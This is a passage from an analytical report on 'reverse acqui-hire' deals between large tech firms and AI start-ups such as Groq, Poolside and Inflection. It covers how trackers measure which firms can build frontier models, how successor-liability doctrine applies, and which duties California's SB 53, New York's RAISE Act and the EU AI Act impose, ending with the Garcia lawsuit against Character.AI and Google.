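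Groq has published the most about its recovery. It raised $750 million at a valuation of $6.9 billion in September 2025, three months before the Nvidia deal (Groq, 2025). In August 2026 it raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, about half the earlier valuation. *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation* (Dina, 2026) describes a company that has stopped competing with Nvidia on chip design and instead sells computing from its own data centres. Co-founder Doug Wightman became chief executive, the second since Jonathan Ross left.

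The lower valuation measures what investors thought the rest of Groq was worth. It does not mean that Groq's shareholders lost half their money, because Nvidia had meanwhile agreed to pay the company about $17 billion. The valuation may overstate what the remaining business was worth, because it may include cash from investors. Groq had raised $650 million in June, as Dina (2026) reported in *Groq’s $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia*. If the $3.5 billion includes both sums and Groq had spent neither, investors valued the business itself at $2.5 billion.

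By other measures Groq is growing. Its developer customers rose from two million before the deal to more than six million in August 2026, according to Groq (2026). It runs 13 data centres and plans to expand from 54 megawatts to over 200 in 2027. But Groq is now a certified operator of Nvidia's systems and intends to spend some of the new money on clusters of Nvidia chips. It is still an active company, but it probably should not be counted as an independent chip designer that competes with Nvidia.

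These outcomes don't prove the deals ruined the start-ups. Inflection had few users, and Adept was short of the money it needed to train larger models, so both might have failed anyway. That explanation fits Groq least well, since investors had given it $750 million only three months before its deal. Without Nvidia's offer, Groq would very likely have kept designing chips, although nobody can say how successfully.

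A deal's terms can also restrict the remaining company. In a complaint to US authorities that became public in January 2025, a whistleblower alleged that Amazon's agreement with Covariant penalised the start-up for certain future sales and licences. The whistleblower described Covariant as a "zombie" that existed mainly to collect a last payment of $20 million. These are one person's allegations, but they show why the word "non-exclusive" in an announcement doesn't establish that a company can still license its technology freely.

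The Poolside and Decart deals are too recent for any of the labels. The Next Web reported that Poolside's founders told investors they were "not ready to share the updated vision". Amazon's deal with Decart had not closed by late November. Useful evidence on Poolside would be Nvidia's planned trillion-parameter model and the names on its technical report. If that model appears before spring 2027, Poolside's former staff will have had less time to work on it than Meta's recruits had before Muse Spark. For Decart, the evidence will be whether Amazon's Trainium chips run the same models faster after the team arrives, and whether Decart releases another model of its own.

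## Updating the list of firms that can build frontier systems

Governments, researchers and journalists keep lists of the firms that can build frontier AI. A reverse acqui-hire can make such a list wrong about both the sending and receiving firms within days. The lists are hard to correct because "can build" is ambiguous. It may mean that a firm has trained a frontier model, that it could train the next one, or only that it can run a model someone else trained.

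### Three meanings of capability

Epoch AI's *Overview* of its model database counts a model as frontier if it was in the top ten for training compute at release. A firm that trained such a model keeps that record permanently, even if the staff who built it leave. Inflection, for example, trained one of the largest models of 2023, and almost everyone who built it has since left.

The definition also covers firms that few people think of as frontier developers. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in a training run as six times the number of model parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024, on about nine trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 340 billion × 9 trillion, or about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the usual estimates for GPT-4. Nvidia had therefore probably trained a frontier model, by Epoch AI's definition,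 two years before its deal with Poolside.

A firm can train the next frontier model only if it currently has all the inputs described at the start, from staff to computing power. The required amounts rise every year, so a firm can lose this ability without losing any employees.

Running a model takes far less than training one. A firm needs the weights, some chips and a few engineers who can serve the model to users. Poolside's Laguna S has 118 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up 118 gigabytes, which fits in the 141 gigabytes of memory on a single Nvidia H200 chip. A trillion-parameter model would just about fit on a server with eight of these chips, but training one takes thousands of chips for weeks.

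| Firm, late 2026 | Has trained a frontier model | Can train the next one | Can run one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Yes, in 2023 | No | Yes |
| Groq | No | No | Yes |
| Poolside | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Probably, in 2024 | Probably | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most questions about policy or competition concern the middle column, which is also the hardest to fill in from public sources.

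### What public trackers would have registered

Epoch AI's model database is the best record of who has trained what. Its *Inclusion* criteria require reliable documentation and a model that someone has actually trained, so a firm that hires a team gets no new entry until it releases something. For the language models in the previous section's cases, that took between four and 17 months. The entries for the firm that lost the team never change, because the database has no way to record that a company can no longer build a model it once built.

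Readers can still use the database afterwards to check whether Poolside's team is credited on an Nvidia model, because DataHub's copy of the data, *All AI Models*, has a field for each model's authors.

Epoch AI's *AI companies* dataset covers staff counts, funding and computing costs for developers near the frontier, but has no formal rule for which companies to include. Total headcount is also too coarse for this purpose. Nvidia has more than 36,000 employees, so 109 arrivals would raise its count by 0.3% at most. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page links to a daily archive of job postings, but only for Anthropic and OpenAI, and postings don't show whom a firm hired.

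Other Epoch AI datasets estimate who holds the world's AI chips and how much computing power the leading developers rent or use. Epoch AI's data centre research also uses satellite images and building permits. None of these sources would show that staff or software had moved between firms. They might not even show that a developer had lost a cluster, since a building looks the same from above when the tenant changes.

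Published safety frameworks, in which firms describe how they will test and secure dangerous models, don't reliably show which firms can build such models. Inflection signed the voluntary commitments announced at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, two months after Microsoft hired nearly all its staff. Nvidia had a framework before the Poolside deal, so the deal would not have changed a list of frameworks.

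Regulators can receive notice of a model before it launches. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a computing threshold. But the rule applies to models, so hiring a team or licensing a pipeline requires no notice. Merger filings would show more, but they are confidential.

News coverage was much faster. According to Forkast, the newsletter Newcomer first reported the Poolside deal on 20 August 2026, and Bloomberg and The Information later confirmed it. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to turn such coverage into a systematic map. They searched Google for each of 36 model developers, month by month, back to November 2022. They then used a language model to extract relationships between organisations, such as investments, supply contracts and partnerships. The result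 covers more than 13,000 documents.

This map should include a deal like Poolside's within about a month. Poolside is not one of the 36 starting companies, but Nvidia is, and the search terms include "deal" and "licensing". They don't include "hired" or "joins", so Meta's recruitment from OpenAI would appear only if an article about it also used one of the search terms. The searches return at most 60 results per company per month, and far more than that is published about Nvidia. Cen and colleagues also exclude individual people from their analyses and leave talent out of their main ranking of companies.

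Of 50 extracted relationships checked by hand, 45 were correct in every field and only one was definitely wrong. Missing transfers are therefore a bigger worry than invented ones. About 80% of the relationships in a given month appear in only one document, so a single paywall can hide a deal.

*Private-Sector AI Indicators*, from Georgetown University's ETO research project, covers a wider range of industries but not every AI company. It also relies partly on patents, which patent offices normally publish 18 months after filing.

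| Source | What changes an entry | Staff transfer? | Pipeline licence? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models | A documented new model | Only through author names | No | 4–17 months in past cases |
| Epoch AI, companies | New figures on staff or money | Only if large for the firm | No | Unclear |
| Epoch AI, chips and data centres | Chips or buildings | No | No | Does not register it |
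| Safety frameworks | A firm publishes or revises one | No | No | Does not register it |
| EU notices | A model above a threshold | No | No | Until the next large model |
| Cen and colleagues | A news story or press release | Sometimes | Yes | About a month |
| News reports | A leak or announcement | Yes, for prominent groups | Yes, if someone leaks it | Days |

### How Poolside lost its cluster

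In October 2025 Poolside seemed close to having everything it needed to build frontier systems. TBPN Digest's *Poolside's Eiso Kant on securing 40,000 GB300s from CoreWeave* (2025) summarises an interview in which Kant described training on roughly 10,000 H200 chips. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was to supply 40,000 newer GB300s at a site in West Texas. Poolside expected the first 250 megawatts of power that December, hoping to avoid the usual wait of 18 to 24 months. According to The Next Web, Nvidia committed up to $1 billion to Poolside, also in October.

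The new cluster would have given Poolside about ten times its existing computing power. It would have had four times as many chips, and by Nvidia's specifications, each GB300 does about two and a half times as much ordinary training arithmetic per second as an H200.

Poolside then failed to raise $2 billion in the six weeks it had, and lost the cluster. Morris reported in the Financial Times article *AI startup Poolside held talks with Google and others* that Nvidia was to have led the round. After the round and the CoreWeave deal collapsed, Poolside approached Google and other cloud companies about reviving the Texas project. The article was public by early April 2026, more than four months before anyone reported the licence.

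The chip market makes Poolside's explanation believable. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* describes a seller's market in which some suppliers ask for up to the full value of a contract in advance. This supports Poolside's account only indirectly, because it describes short rentals and large AI developers can get longer contracts.

Poolside had 10,000 H200s, equivalent to about 4,000 GB300s. Its management thought it needed 10,000 to 20,000 GB300s to compete with frontier developers, so it had 20% to 40% of that amount.

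Poolside's know-how was much stronger. In Latent Space's *Inside the Model Factory*, a podcast recorded in July 2026, Kant said that fewer than 105 researchers and engineers were running 10,000 to 20,000 experiments a month. They had taken Laguna S from the start of training to launch in eight weeks, and on some tests it beat a Thinking Machines Lab model nearly ten times its size. Even so, Kant said Poolside was "not at the frontier yet".

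Poolside's case shows that a good team and pipeline aren't enough without chips, but the company may have lacked more than chips. Investors may have held back because they doubted that the team could use 40,000 chips well, and that ability was never tested.

### Scoring Poolside and Nvidia

The scores below show the change in August 2026. For each input, a firm gets 0 if it has none, 1 if it has enough for a small model, 2 for a strong model behind the frontier, and 3 for the next frontier model. The scores are judgements, and the later ones assume that most of the 109 people accepted Nvidia's offers.

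| Input | Poolside, July | Poolside, after the deal | Nvidia, July | Nvidia, after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2 | 0–1 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Pipeline | 2 | 1–2 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Computing power | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Money | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 0–1 | 2 | 2–3 |

If Kant's July figures were right, Nvidia made more offers than Poolside had researchers and engineers, so Poolside's staff score drops furthest. The founders and anyone who declined an offer remain. Poolside's pipeline score falls less because the company still owns the software.

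Poolside's money score stays at 1 because the licence fee will go to investors, leaving the company with only Nvidia's $1 billion investment. Management's estimate of a tenfold increase for the next year's frontier implies at least 100,000 to 200,000 chips. Those would cost $5 billion to $10 billion at $50,000 per chip, the price implied by the lost cluster ($2 billion for 40,000 chips).

Nvidia had its own Nemotron models and staff before the deal. Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the Poolside engineers would work on Nemotron. Nvidia's score of 3 for computing power depends on its management choosing to use chips for Nemotron instead of selling them.

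The lowest score is a better summary than the total. A firm with unlimited money and chips but no staff or pipeline would total 6, the same as Poolside in July, and neither could train a frontier model on its own. But the lowest score doesn't account for some firms' ability to exchange one input for another. Nvidia could spend $6 billion to get access to Poolside's team and software, although Poolside couldn't use that same good team to raise $2 billion in six weeks.

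The dates matter as much as the scores. On this evidence, Poolside lost its chance to train a frontier model around January 2026, when it lost the cluster, and not in August, when Newcomer reported the deal. Its public activity in between gave the opposite impression. In July it launched Laguna S, and Kant said it was hiring for every kind of research and engineering role. It had also just begun a 39-day training run for the much larger Laguna M, due to end around 22 August, two days after Newcomer's report. It is unclear which company's staff, if any, will finish that model.

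### One pipeline at two firms

Under the non-exclusive licence, Poolside and Nvidia can both use the Model Factory, but most of the people who know how it works may now be at one of them. A tracker that records only who has the software would miss this and show that the number of firms with this capability had doubled.

Poolside's Model Factory has grown from a handful of components to thousands, and Kant compares it to the manufacturer Foxconn. His description suggests that someone who had been there from the early days could rebuild it, because they saw every decision, but a visitor today could not. Poolside's first few employees once spent three weeks tracing a fault in their optimiser, the part of the software that adjusts a model's weights. They ended up discarding a setting they had trusted because it came from a published paper, and the finished code contains the right setting but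 may not explain why it was chosen.

The two copies will also diverge as Nvidia's engineers adapt theirs to larger clusters and new chips. Poolside had not yet moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, so the staff who stay will have to make that move or keep training on older hardware. Poolside would need a contractual right to use Nvidia's improvements, and it is unclear whether it has one.

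Poolside's copy may remain useful. Its engineers kept every version of the code and data, and Kant says they can still reproduce runs from two years ago. AI agents already write code, launch jobs and evaluate the results. One engineer became a productive reinforcement-learning researcher in about six months. If Poolside hired a small new team and found the chips, that team might therefore learn the system faster than the Foxconn comparison implies.

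For now, the record should have two entries for the pipeline. Nvidia's should read "holds and maintains" once the engineers start work, and Poolside's should read "holds" until there is evidence that someone is training new models with it. If Poolside licenses the software to a third company without sending any staff, that company's entry should also read "holds."

### Errors that lists tend to make

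Companies stay on lists for too long after losing their staff. Cen and colleagues started their map in 2026 from 36 developers, including Adept and Inflection. Including those two makes sense for searches that go back to 2022, but anyone who used the same names as a list of current developers would count a company with four employees and another that has given up building large models. Reviewing each entry on a set date, perhaps six months after the last new model or large hiring deal, would catch most of these cases.

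The opposite error is to leave out the receiving firm until it releases a model. A list based on releases would have omitted Microsoft for the 17 months between its deal with Inflection and its first large model. A "building" category for firms that have all the inputs but no result yet avoids this error without assuming that they will succeed.

A tracker can also easily count one team twice. For example, if it has an old figure of 105 technical staff at Poolside and adds 109 to Nvidia's total when the deal is announced, it counts 214 people, about twice the real number. Author lists cause the same error, because a technical report still names Poolside as its authors' employer after they leave. A tracker can avoid this by recording one current employer and a start date for each person, and subtracting them from the old firm on the day it adds them to the new one.

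Finally, trackers can overreact to famous names. Amar Subramanya's quick moves from Google to Microsoft and then Apple didn't create two new frontier developers. Trackers should note a senior hire, but move a firm up the list only if it has the other inputs or is visibly acquiring them. Discovery Loop's founders and funding justify watching it closely, but not yet listing it beside Google.

### Tracking chips, people or both

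Computing power has several advantages as the main indicator. Large clusters need buildings, power connections and thousands of chips, all of which are hard to hide. Long waits for power give outsiders some warning. Researchers can count cooling units on satellite images without invading anyone's privacy. Poolside's experience also suggests that a firm without enough chips will not reach the frontier, however good its staff are.

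But computing power alone doesn't show which of the firms that have plenty of it can build frontier systems. CoreWeave rents out huge clusters but trains no frontier models. Microsoft had far more chips than Inflection in early 2024 and still wanted Inflection's people. Tracking only chips would have shown no change at either Poolside or Nvidia in August 2026, when more than a hundred model builders had offers to move from one to the other. Achieving a given result also takes less computing power over time, so a fixed cut-off gradually misses more firms.

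Tracking individual people fills part of that gap but takes a lot of work. Checking 20 teams of 100 people every three months means 8,000 checks a year. At three minutes each, that is 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, not counting the time needed to resolve cases where a profile is out of date or two people share a name. Automated collection is faster, but professional networking sites usually forbid it.

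The privacy harms are harder to quantify. A list of the hundred people who know how to run a particular training pipeline would be as useful to recruiters, criminals and foreign intelligence services as to researchers. Some of the people on it may have left a job for private reasons. European data-protection law treats a name and job history as personal data even if the person has put them online. Poolside had an office in Paris, so anyone tracking its staff may need a legal basis for keeping the list and may have to notify the people on it.

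Publishing totals by role instead of names removes much of the risk. "Eight of eleven pretraining staff moved" is also more informative than a headcount. But a team may have only one head of pretraining, so roles held by one or two people should be merged into larger groups unless the employer has already announced the move. The underlying names can be deleted after two years, because most of the departures that Kim's research would predict should have happened by then.

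The better approach is to use computing power to choose which firms to watch. Perhaps a dozen have, or could soon rent, enough chips to train a frontier model, and a tracker needs to know which experienced teams join them. It should also watch any small company that has trained a large model, even one with few chips, because the next team to join a firm with enough chips is likely to come from such a company. This means following a few hundred people in key roles rather than the whole profession.

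Chips may come to matter more, relative to experienced researchers, as AI agents take over more of the work. At Poolside in July, researchers were still supplying the ideas and helping with the debugging. While that remains true, a firm with enough chips has a reason to pay for people who have built frontier systems before.

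## Deciding which legal duties bind the receiving firm

AI safety laws assign duties to whoever trains a model or puts it on the market, so being able to build a frontier model doesn't by itself give a firm legal duties. These duties are separate from successor liability, the rules on when a firm that receives another's business also takes on its obligations, which mostly concern old debts and past harm. A receiving firm can therefore owe duties of its own even if it inherits none of a start-up's obligations. It can also obtain all of a laboratory's know-how and owe no duties for some months, until it trains a model or puts one on the market.

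### When a firm inherits obligations

In a merger, the surviving company takes on the debts, contracts and lawsuits of both companies. A firm that only buys assets normally takes on the liabilities it agrees to and no others. The law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck explains the exceptions that New York's highest court recognised in 1983, in *Schumacher v. Richards Shear*. A buyer may have to answer for the seller's wrongs if:

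- it agreed to, expressly or by implication;
- the deal was in substance a merger, which lawyers call a de facto merger;
- the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller;
- the parties made the deal fraudulently, to escape the seller's obligations.

A person with a claim against Inflection would probably try to hold Microsoft liable under the de facto merger exception. New York courts look at whether the seller's owners become owners of the buyer, whether the seller stops trading and dissolves, whether the buyer takes over the debts needed to keep the business running, and whether managers, staff and operations carry on as before. Inflection fits the last factor well, since nearly all its staff moved and Fridman describes Microsoft as taking up the start-up's old mission.

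The other factors weigh against a de facto merger. Inflection still exists and has customers, and its investors received cash rather than Microsoft shares. The law firm Ashurst describes this as the usual arrangement. The receiving firm pays no purchase price to shareholders, but investors can withhold the consents the deal needs until they get a share of the money, which often covers what they invested. A federal appeals court applying New York law held in 2003 that a deal was not a de facto merger because the seller's owners had gained no stake in the buyer. Under that reasoning, a reverse acqui-hire paid for in cash is not a de facto merger, however many people move.

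Groq is a slightly harder case. Some of the executives and staff who allegedly received Nvidia stock presumably owned Groq shares, and a claimant could argue that this shows continuity of ownership. Nvidia could respond that the stock was pay for future work and that Groq is still in business.

The remaining exceptions look even weaker. Courts usually find a mere continuation only where the same people own and run both companies and only one company remains afterwards, and Microsoft is plainly not a continuation of Inflection. Fraud is hard to show when the receiving firm has paid hundreds of millions of dollars. An implied agreement is possible if the receiving firm starts paying the start-up's suppliers or handling its customers' complaints, so it is worth checking for either.

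However, if passing the fee on to investors leaves the start-up unable to pay its debts, creditors can sometimes recover the money from those investors. Anyone with a claim against Poolside has a better chance of collecting before the company distributes Nvidia's money.

The answer can also depend on which state's law applies. *Successor Liability* (2024), a post on the legal site DealLawyers.com, calls the de facto merger doctrine one of the most widely asserted grounds for these claims and warns that determining the applicable law can be complicated. California, for example, sometimes holds a firm that continues a manufacturer's product line liable for defects in units the original manufacturer sold. New York has refused to adopt that rule. California's rule also requires that the deal destroyed the injured person's remedy against the original manufacturer, which would be hard to argue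 about Groq.

The British authority's finding that Microsoft had acquired Inflection's business doesn't help a claimant much either, because a firm can control a business for competition purposes without owing its debts. But a claimant can also sue a receiving firm without relying on successor liability. If Microsoft puts Inflection's technology into Copilot and Copilot injures someone, the claim is about Microsoft's own product.

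### Whom the American laws cover

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. The text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, so hiring people who have trained one doesn't make a firm a frontier developer.

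Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Only large developers face the Act's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

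An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, writes that affiliates may include major investors. That seems right only for investors with control. Nvidia's new stake of about 7.7% in Poolside would be far too small by itself to give it control, and a non-exclusive licence gives no control over the company that grants it. Affiliation also matters only for the revenue test, so a parent company doesn't become a frontier developer just because its subsidiary trained a model.

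The revenue test could make a start-up a large frontier developer just after it loses the staff who would write its framework. A licence fee is probably revenue, so a start-up that had trained a frontier model and then received a few billion dollars for licensing its pipeline could meet the test for the following year.

New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, checked against the official code on 10 November 2026, gives an effective date of 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's computing threshold, revenue test and definition of an affiliate. It is stricter than California's law on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, and it allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

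New York, unlike California, also prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, which should help anyone tracking who builds these models.

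These definitions may soon change. The California Department of Technology must recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and each year after, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. New York's new office can write detailed rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### The clause New York dropped

An earlier version of the RAISE Act, a New York State Senate bill, covered transfers. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none, the recipient would have become the developer and taken on all the duties. The final Act replaced the whole article, and its definitions omit this clause.

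Losing the old clause makes no difference for reverse acqui-hires. A start-up that grants a non-exclusive licence keeps its rights in the model, so the duties would have stayed with the start-up even under the clause. The clause also covered only models, so Nvidia could have bought Poolside's entire training pipeline without triggering it.

The change matters more when a model is sold outright. Under the final text, the seller remains a frontier developer because it "has trained" the model, but a buyer that trains no models is not one. The text still requires the disclosure statement to be renewed whenever ownership of the model changes. If the buyer is not already a large frontier developer, it is unclear who would file the new statement.

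A reverse acqui-hire could still force a renewal in another way. A developer must update its statement after any material change, and the statement names three people officials can contact. If those three leave for the receiving firm, the start-up very probably has to file again.

### Whom the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act places duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", regardless of revenue. The provider is the person or company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how officials interpret the Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations,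 the Act presumes systemic risk, and the provider must test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, trained with about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk but fall well below the American threshold.

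A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. The European Commission (2025) suggests treating a change as significant if it took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider then has to document only its changes and the data it used for them. If the original carried systemic risk, however, the heavier duties for such models also apply to the new version.

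If the modifying firm can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the guidelines use the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which may be far lower than a third of the actual figure. This should seldom happen after a reverse acqui-hire, because the firm has hired the people who know the figure.

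The same work by the same people can also have different legal consequences depending on which company they do it for. Further training by the original provider counts as part of the original model's lifecycle, however much computing power it uses. If the team moves to another company and continues the training for that company, the work counts as a modification by an outsider, and the one-third test applies.

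These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final reading of the Act.

### Three cases under the three laws

Suppose a start-up trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and licensed it non-exclusively to a much larger firm that does not control the start-up. The model runs in California, New York and the EU, and the receiving firm's revenue is above $500 million.

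| The receiving firm... | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the licensed model unchanged | The start-up remains the developer. The receiving firm has no duties unless other models make it a frontier developer | As in California, but a firm that is already a large frontier developer needs a disclosure statement to operate the model | The start-up is the provider, unless it clearly excluded the EU market; then the receiving firm is |
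| Fine-tunes it | Duties if the firm's own fine-tuning exceeds 10²⁶ operations; otherwise unclear | As in California | Duties if fine-tuning takes more than a third of the original computing power |
| Trains a new model with the hired team and pipeline | Duties from the start of training, if the firm intends to exceed 10²⁶ operations | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Duties as provider; notice within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed 10²⁵ operations |

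The duties that come with running the model unchanged are simple to work out for a firm that has never trained a frontier model, but more complicated for Google or Microsoft. The framework that California requires has to cover the developer's own frontier models, and a licensed model arguably isn't one. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies when a frontier developer releases "a new frontier model", with no requirement that the developer made it. A firm that already counts as a frontier developer would be wise to publish a report if it offers a start-up's unreleased model to its cloud customers.

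The start-up may also have to produce a report. Under both American laws, giving a third party a model to use, modify or copy counts as deploying it, so the licence itself can count as deployment. There is an exception for sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation, and lawyers for a start-up whose whole team is moving would probably rely on it.

In the EU, the contract between the firms can partly determine which legal duties bind the receiving firm. If a start-up licenses its model outside the EU and clearly rules out use in the EU, a receiving firm that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider. Any licence that becomes public is therefore worth checking for a territorial restriction.

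The American texts are least clear about fine-tuning. California and New York both count the original training run and later modifications when they measure a model, but they define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". Suppose a start-up used 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the receiving firm added 4 × 10²⁵. The finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold, but neither company used that much. If only each company's own use counts, nobody is the developer of this frontier model. If the receiving firm must also count the start-up's run, then a firm that adds a trivial amount of fine-tuning to a large model might become a frontier developer, which legislators probably didn't intend. Under the EU's test, the receiving firm is clearly a provider because it added half the original amount of computing power.

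New York's governor expected original developers to keep reporting incidents after others had modified their models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo saying that when an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, the developer's report may describe the limits of its knowledge. The final Act has no such sentence. A start-up has to report an incident only if it discovers it, and after losing its engineers it may never learn of one at the receiving firm.

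### When duties begin, and when nobody has them

Under both American laws, a receiving firm that hires a team and licenses a pipeline has no new duties until it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. It can prepare for months, as Meta's new division did, without any duties for the new project, although its duties for any existing frontier models continue.

The EU could receive notice of a model before training begins. Developers allocate computing power before a large run, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission starts.

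The thresholds exclude more than the timing does. Poolside had roughly 10,000 H200 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the usual number format. If its 39-day training run for Laguna M used all of them at 40% of that speed, it took about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. That would be just enough to fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules, but only about an eighth of the threshold in the American laws. Poolside would have needed more than nine months of continuous training on the same cluster to become a frontier developer in California. Inflection reported that its largest model of 2023 took about 10²⁵ operations to train, so Microsoft could have run that model for years without either American law applying to it.

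Nvidia's planned trillion-parameter model could fall above or below the laws' compute thresholds, because the announced parameter count alone doesn't determine how much compute training takes. By the previous section's rule of thumb, a model that uses every parameter for every token and trains on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to meet the thresholds in all three laws. If it uses only 5% of its parameters at a time, as mixture-of-experts designs can, training on the same data takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and even the EU would not presume systemic risk.

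Another gap arises when the start-up remains responsible but has little capacity to act. If a company like Adept, with only four people left, had trained a frontier model, it would still be the frontier developer under SB 53. It would have to report incidents, but with revenue under $500 million it would not need a safety framework or face civil penalties. If it dissolved, a licensee running the model unchanged would not become the frontier developer in its place.

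Tying duties to training is defensible. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and hiring engineers does not in itself endanger anyone. Most of the receiving firms in these deals also meet the revenue test, so any frontier model they train will bring the full set of duties. But officials learn of a new competitor late, after it has committed its chips to training. A rule requiring large developers to report a mass hiring or a pipeline licence would give officials more notice, but none of the three laws contains one.

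### The lawsuits against Character.AI and Google

The best-known attempt to hold a receiving firm responsible for a start-up's product is the lawsuit Megan Garcia filed in October 2024 against Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become intensely attached to Character.AI's chatbots, died by suicide. By the time she sued, Google had rehired both founders and licensed the company's technology.

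Setzer died in February 2024, five months before Google's deal, so Garcia had to base her case against Google on its earlier conduct. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her allegations. The founders had built a conversational model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in November 2021 to start Character.AI. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing and received a note that it could convert into shares.

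Garcia's lawyers argued that Google had in effect supplied a component of Character.AI's product. Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and that made the product defective. Judge Anne Conway held that using technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had described publicly, would not be enough. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI's design, and that the product could not have existed without Google's chips. In May 2025, Conway ruled that these allegations were enough for the claim to proceed.

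The lawyers also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character.AI's wrongdoing, a claim that requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it. They relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of its own chatbots to show knowledge, and on the cloud services to show substantial help. Routine business services don't count as substantial help, but the judge accepted the allegation that Google had adapted the cloud services to Character.AI's needs.

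Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025) quotes Google's reply that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed Character.AI's app. But at this stage of a case, a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the judge could not consider evidence of what Google or Character.AI had done to fix the problems after 2021. With that evidence, the judge might have reached the opposite finding on knowledge. The cloud services might also have proved more ordinary than Garcia described.

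No court decided the question. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy) reports that a filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had reached a settlement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, described the agreement as "in principle". The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or ask to reopen it, JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

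The order shows that a firm that supplied a start-up with technology and tailored services, and had reason to know of the danger, may not succeed in getting a case dismissed early by pointing out that the start-up is a separate company. It doesn't show that a reverse acqui-hire makes the larger firm liable for the start-up, though press accounts sometimes treat the case as proof of that. Neither theory depended on Google being Character.AI's successor, and both would have applied equally if Google had never licensed the model or rehired anyone. A settlement is also not a finding of fault, and one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

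Discovery Loop's ties to Google resemble Character.AI's in its early years. These ties create no liability without a harmful product and evidence of what Google knew. But for companies like these, earlier supply contracts and investments may matter more than the transfer itself. A licence to the larger firm gives it the start-up's technology, so the licence is weak evidence that the larger firm helped build the start-up's product.

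## Checking which safety commitments survive and writing ones that do

Until a receiving firm's legal duties begin, the public depends on the firms' voluntary promises. These promises belong to the company that made them, so they stay there when the people who wrote them leave.

Four steps show what survived a transfer:

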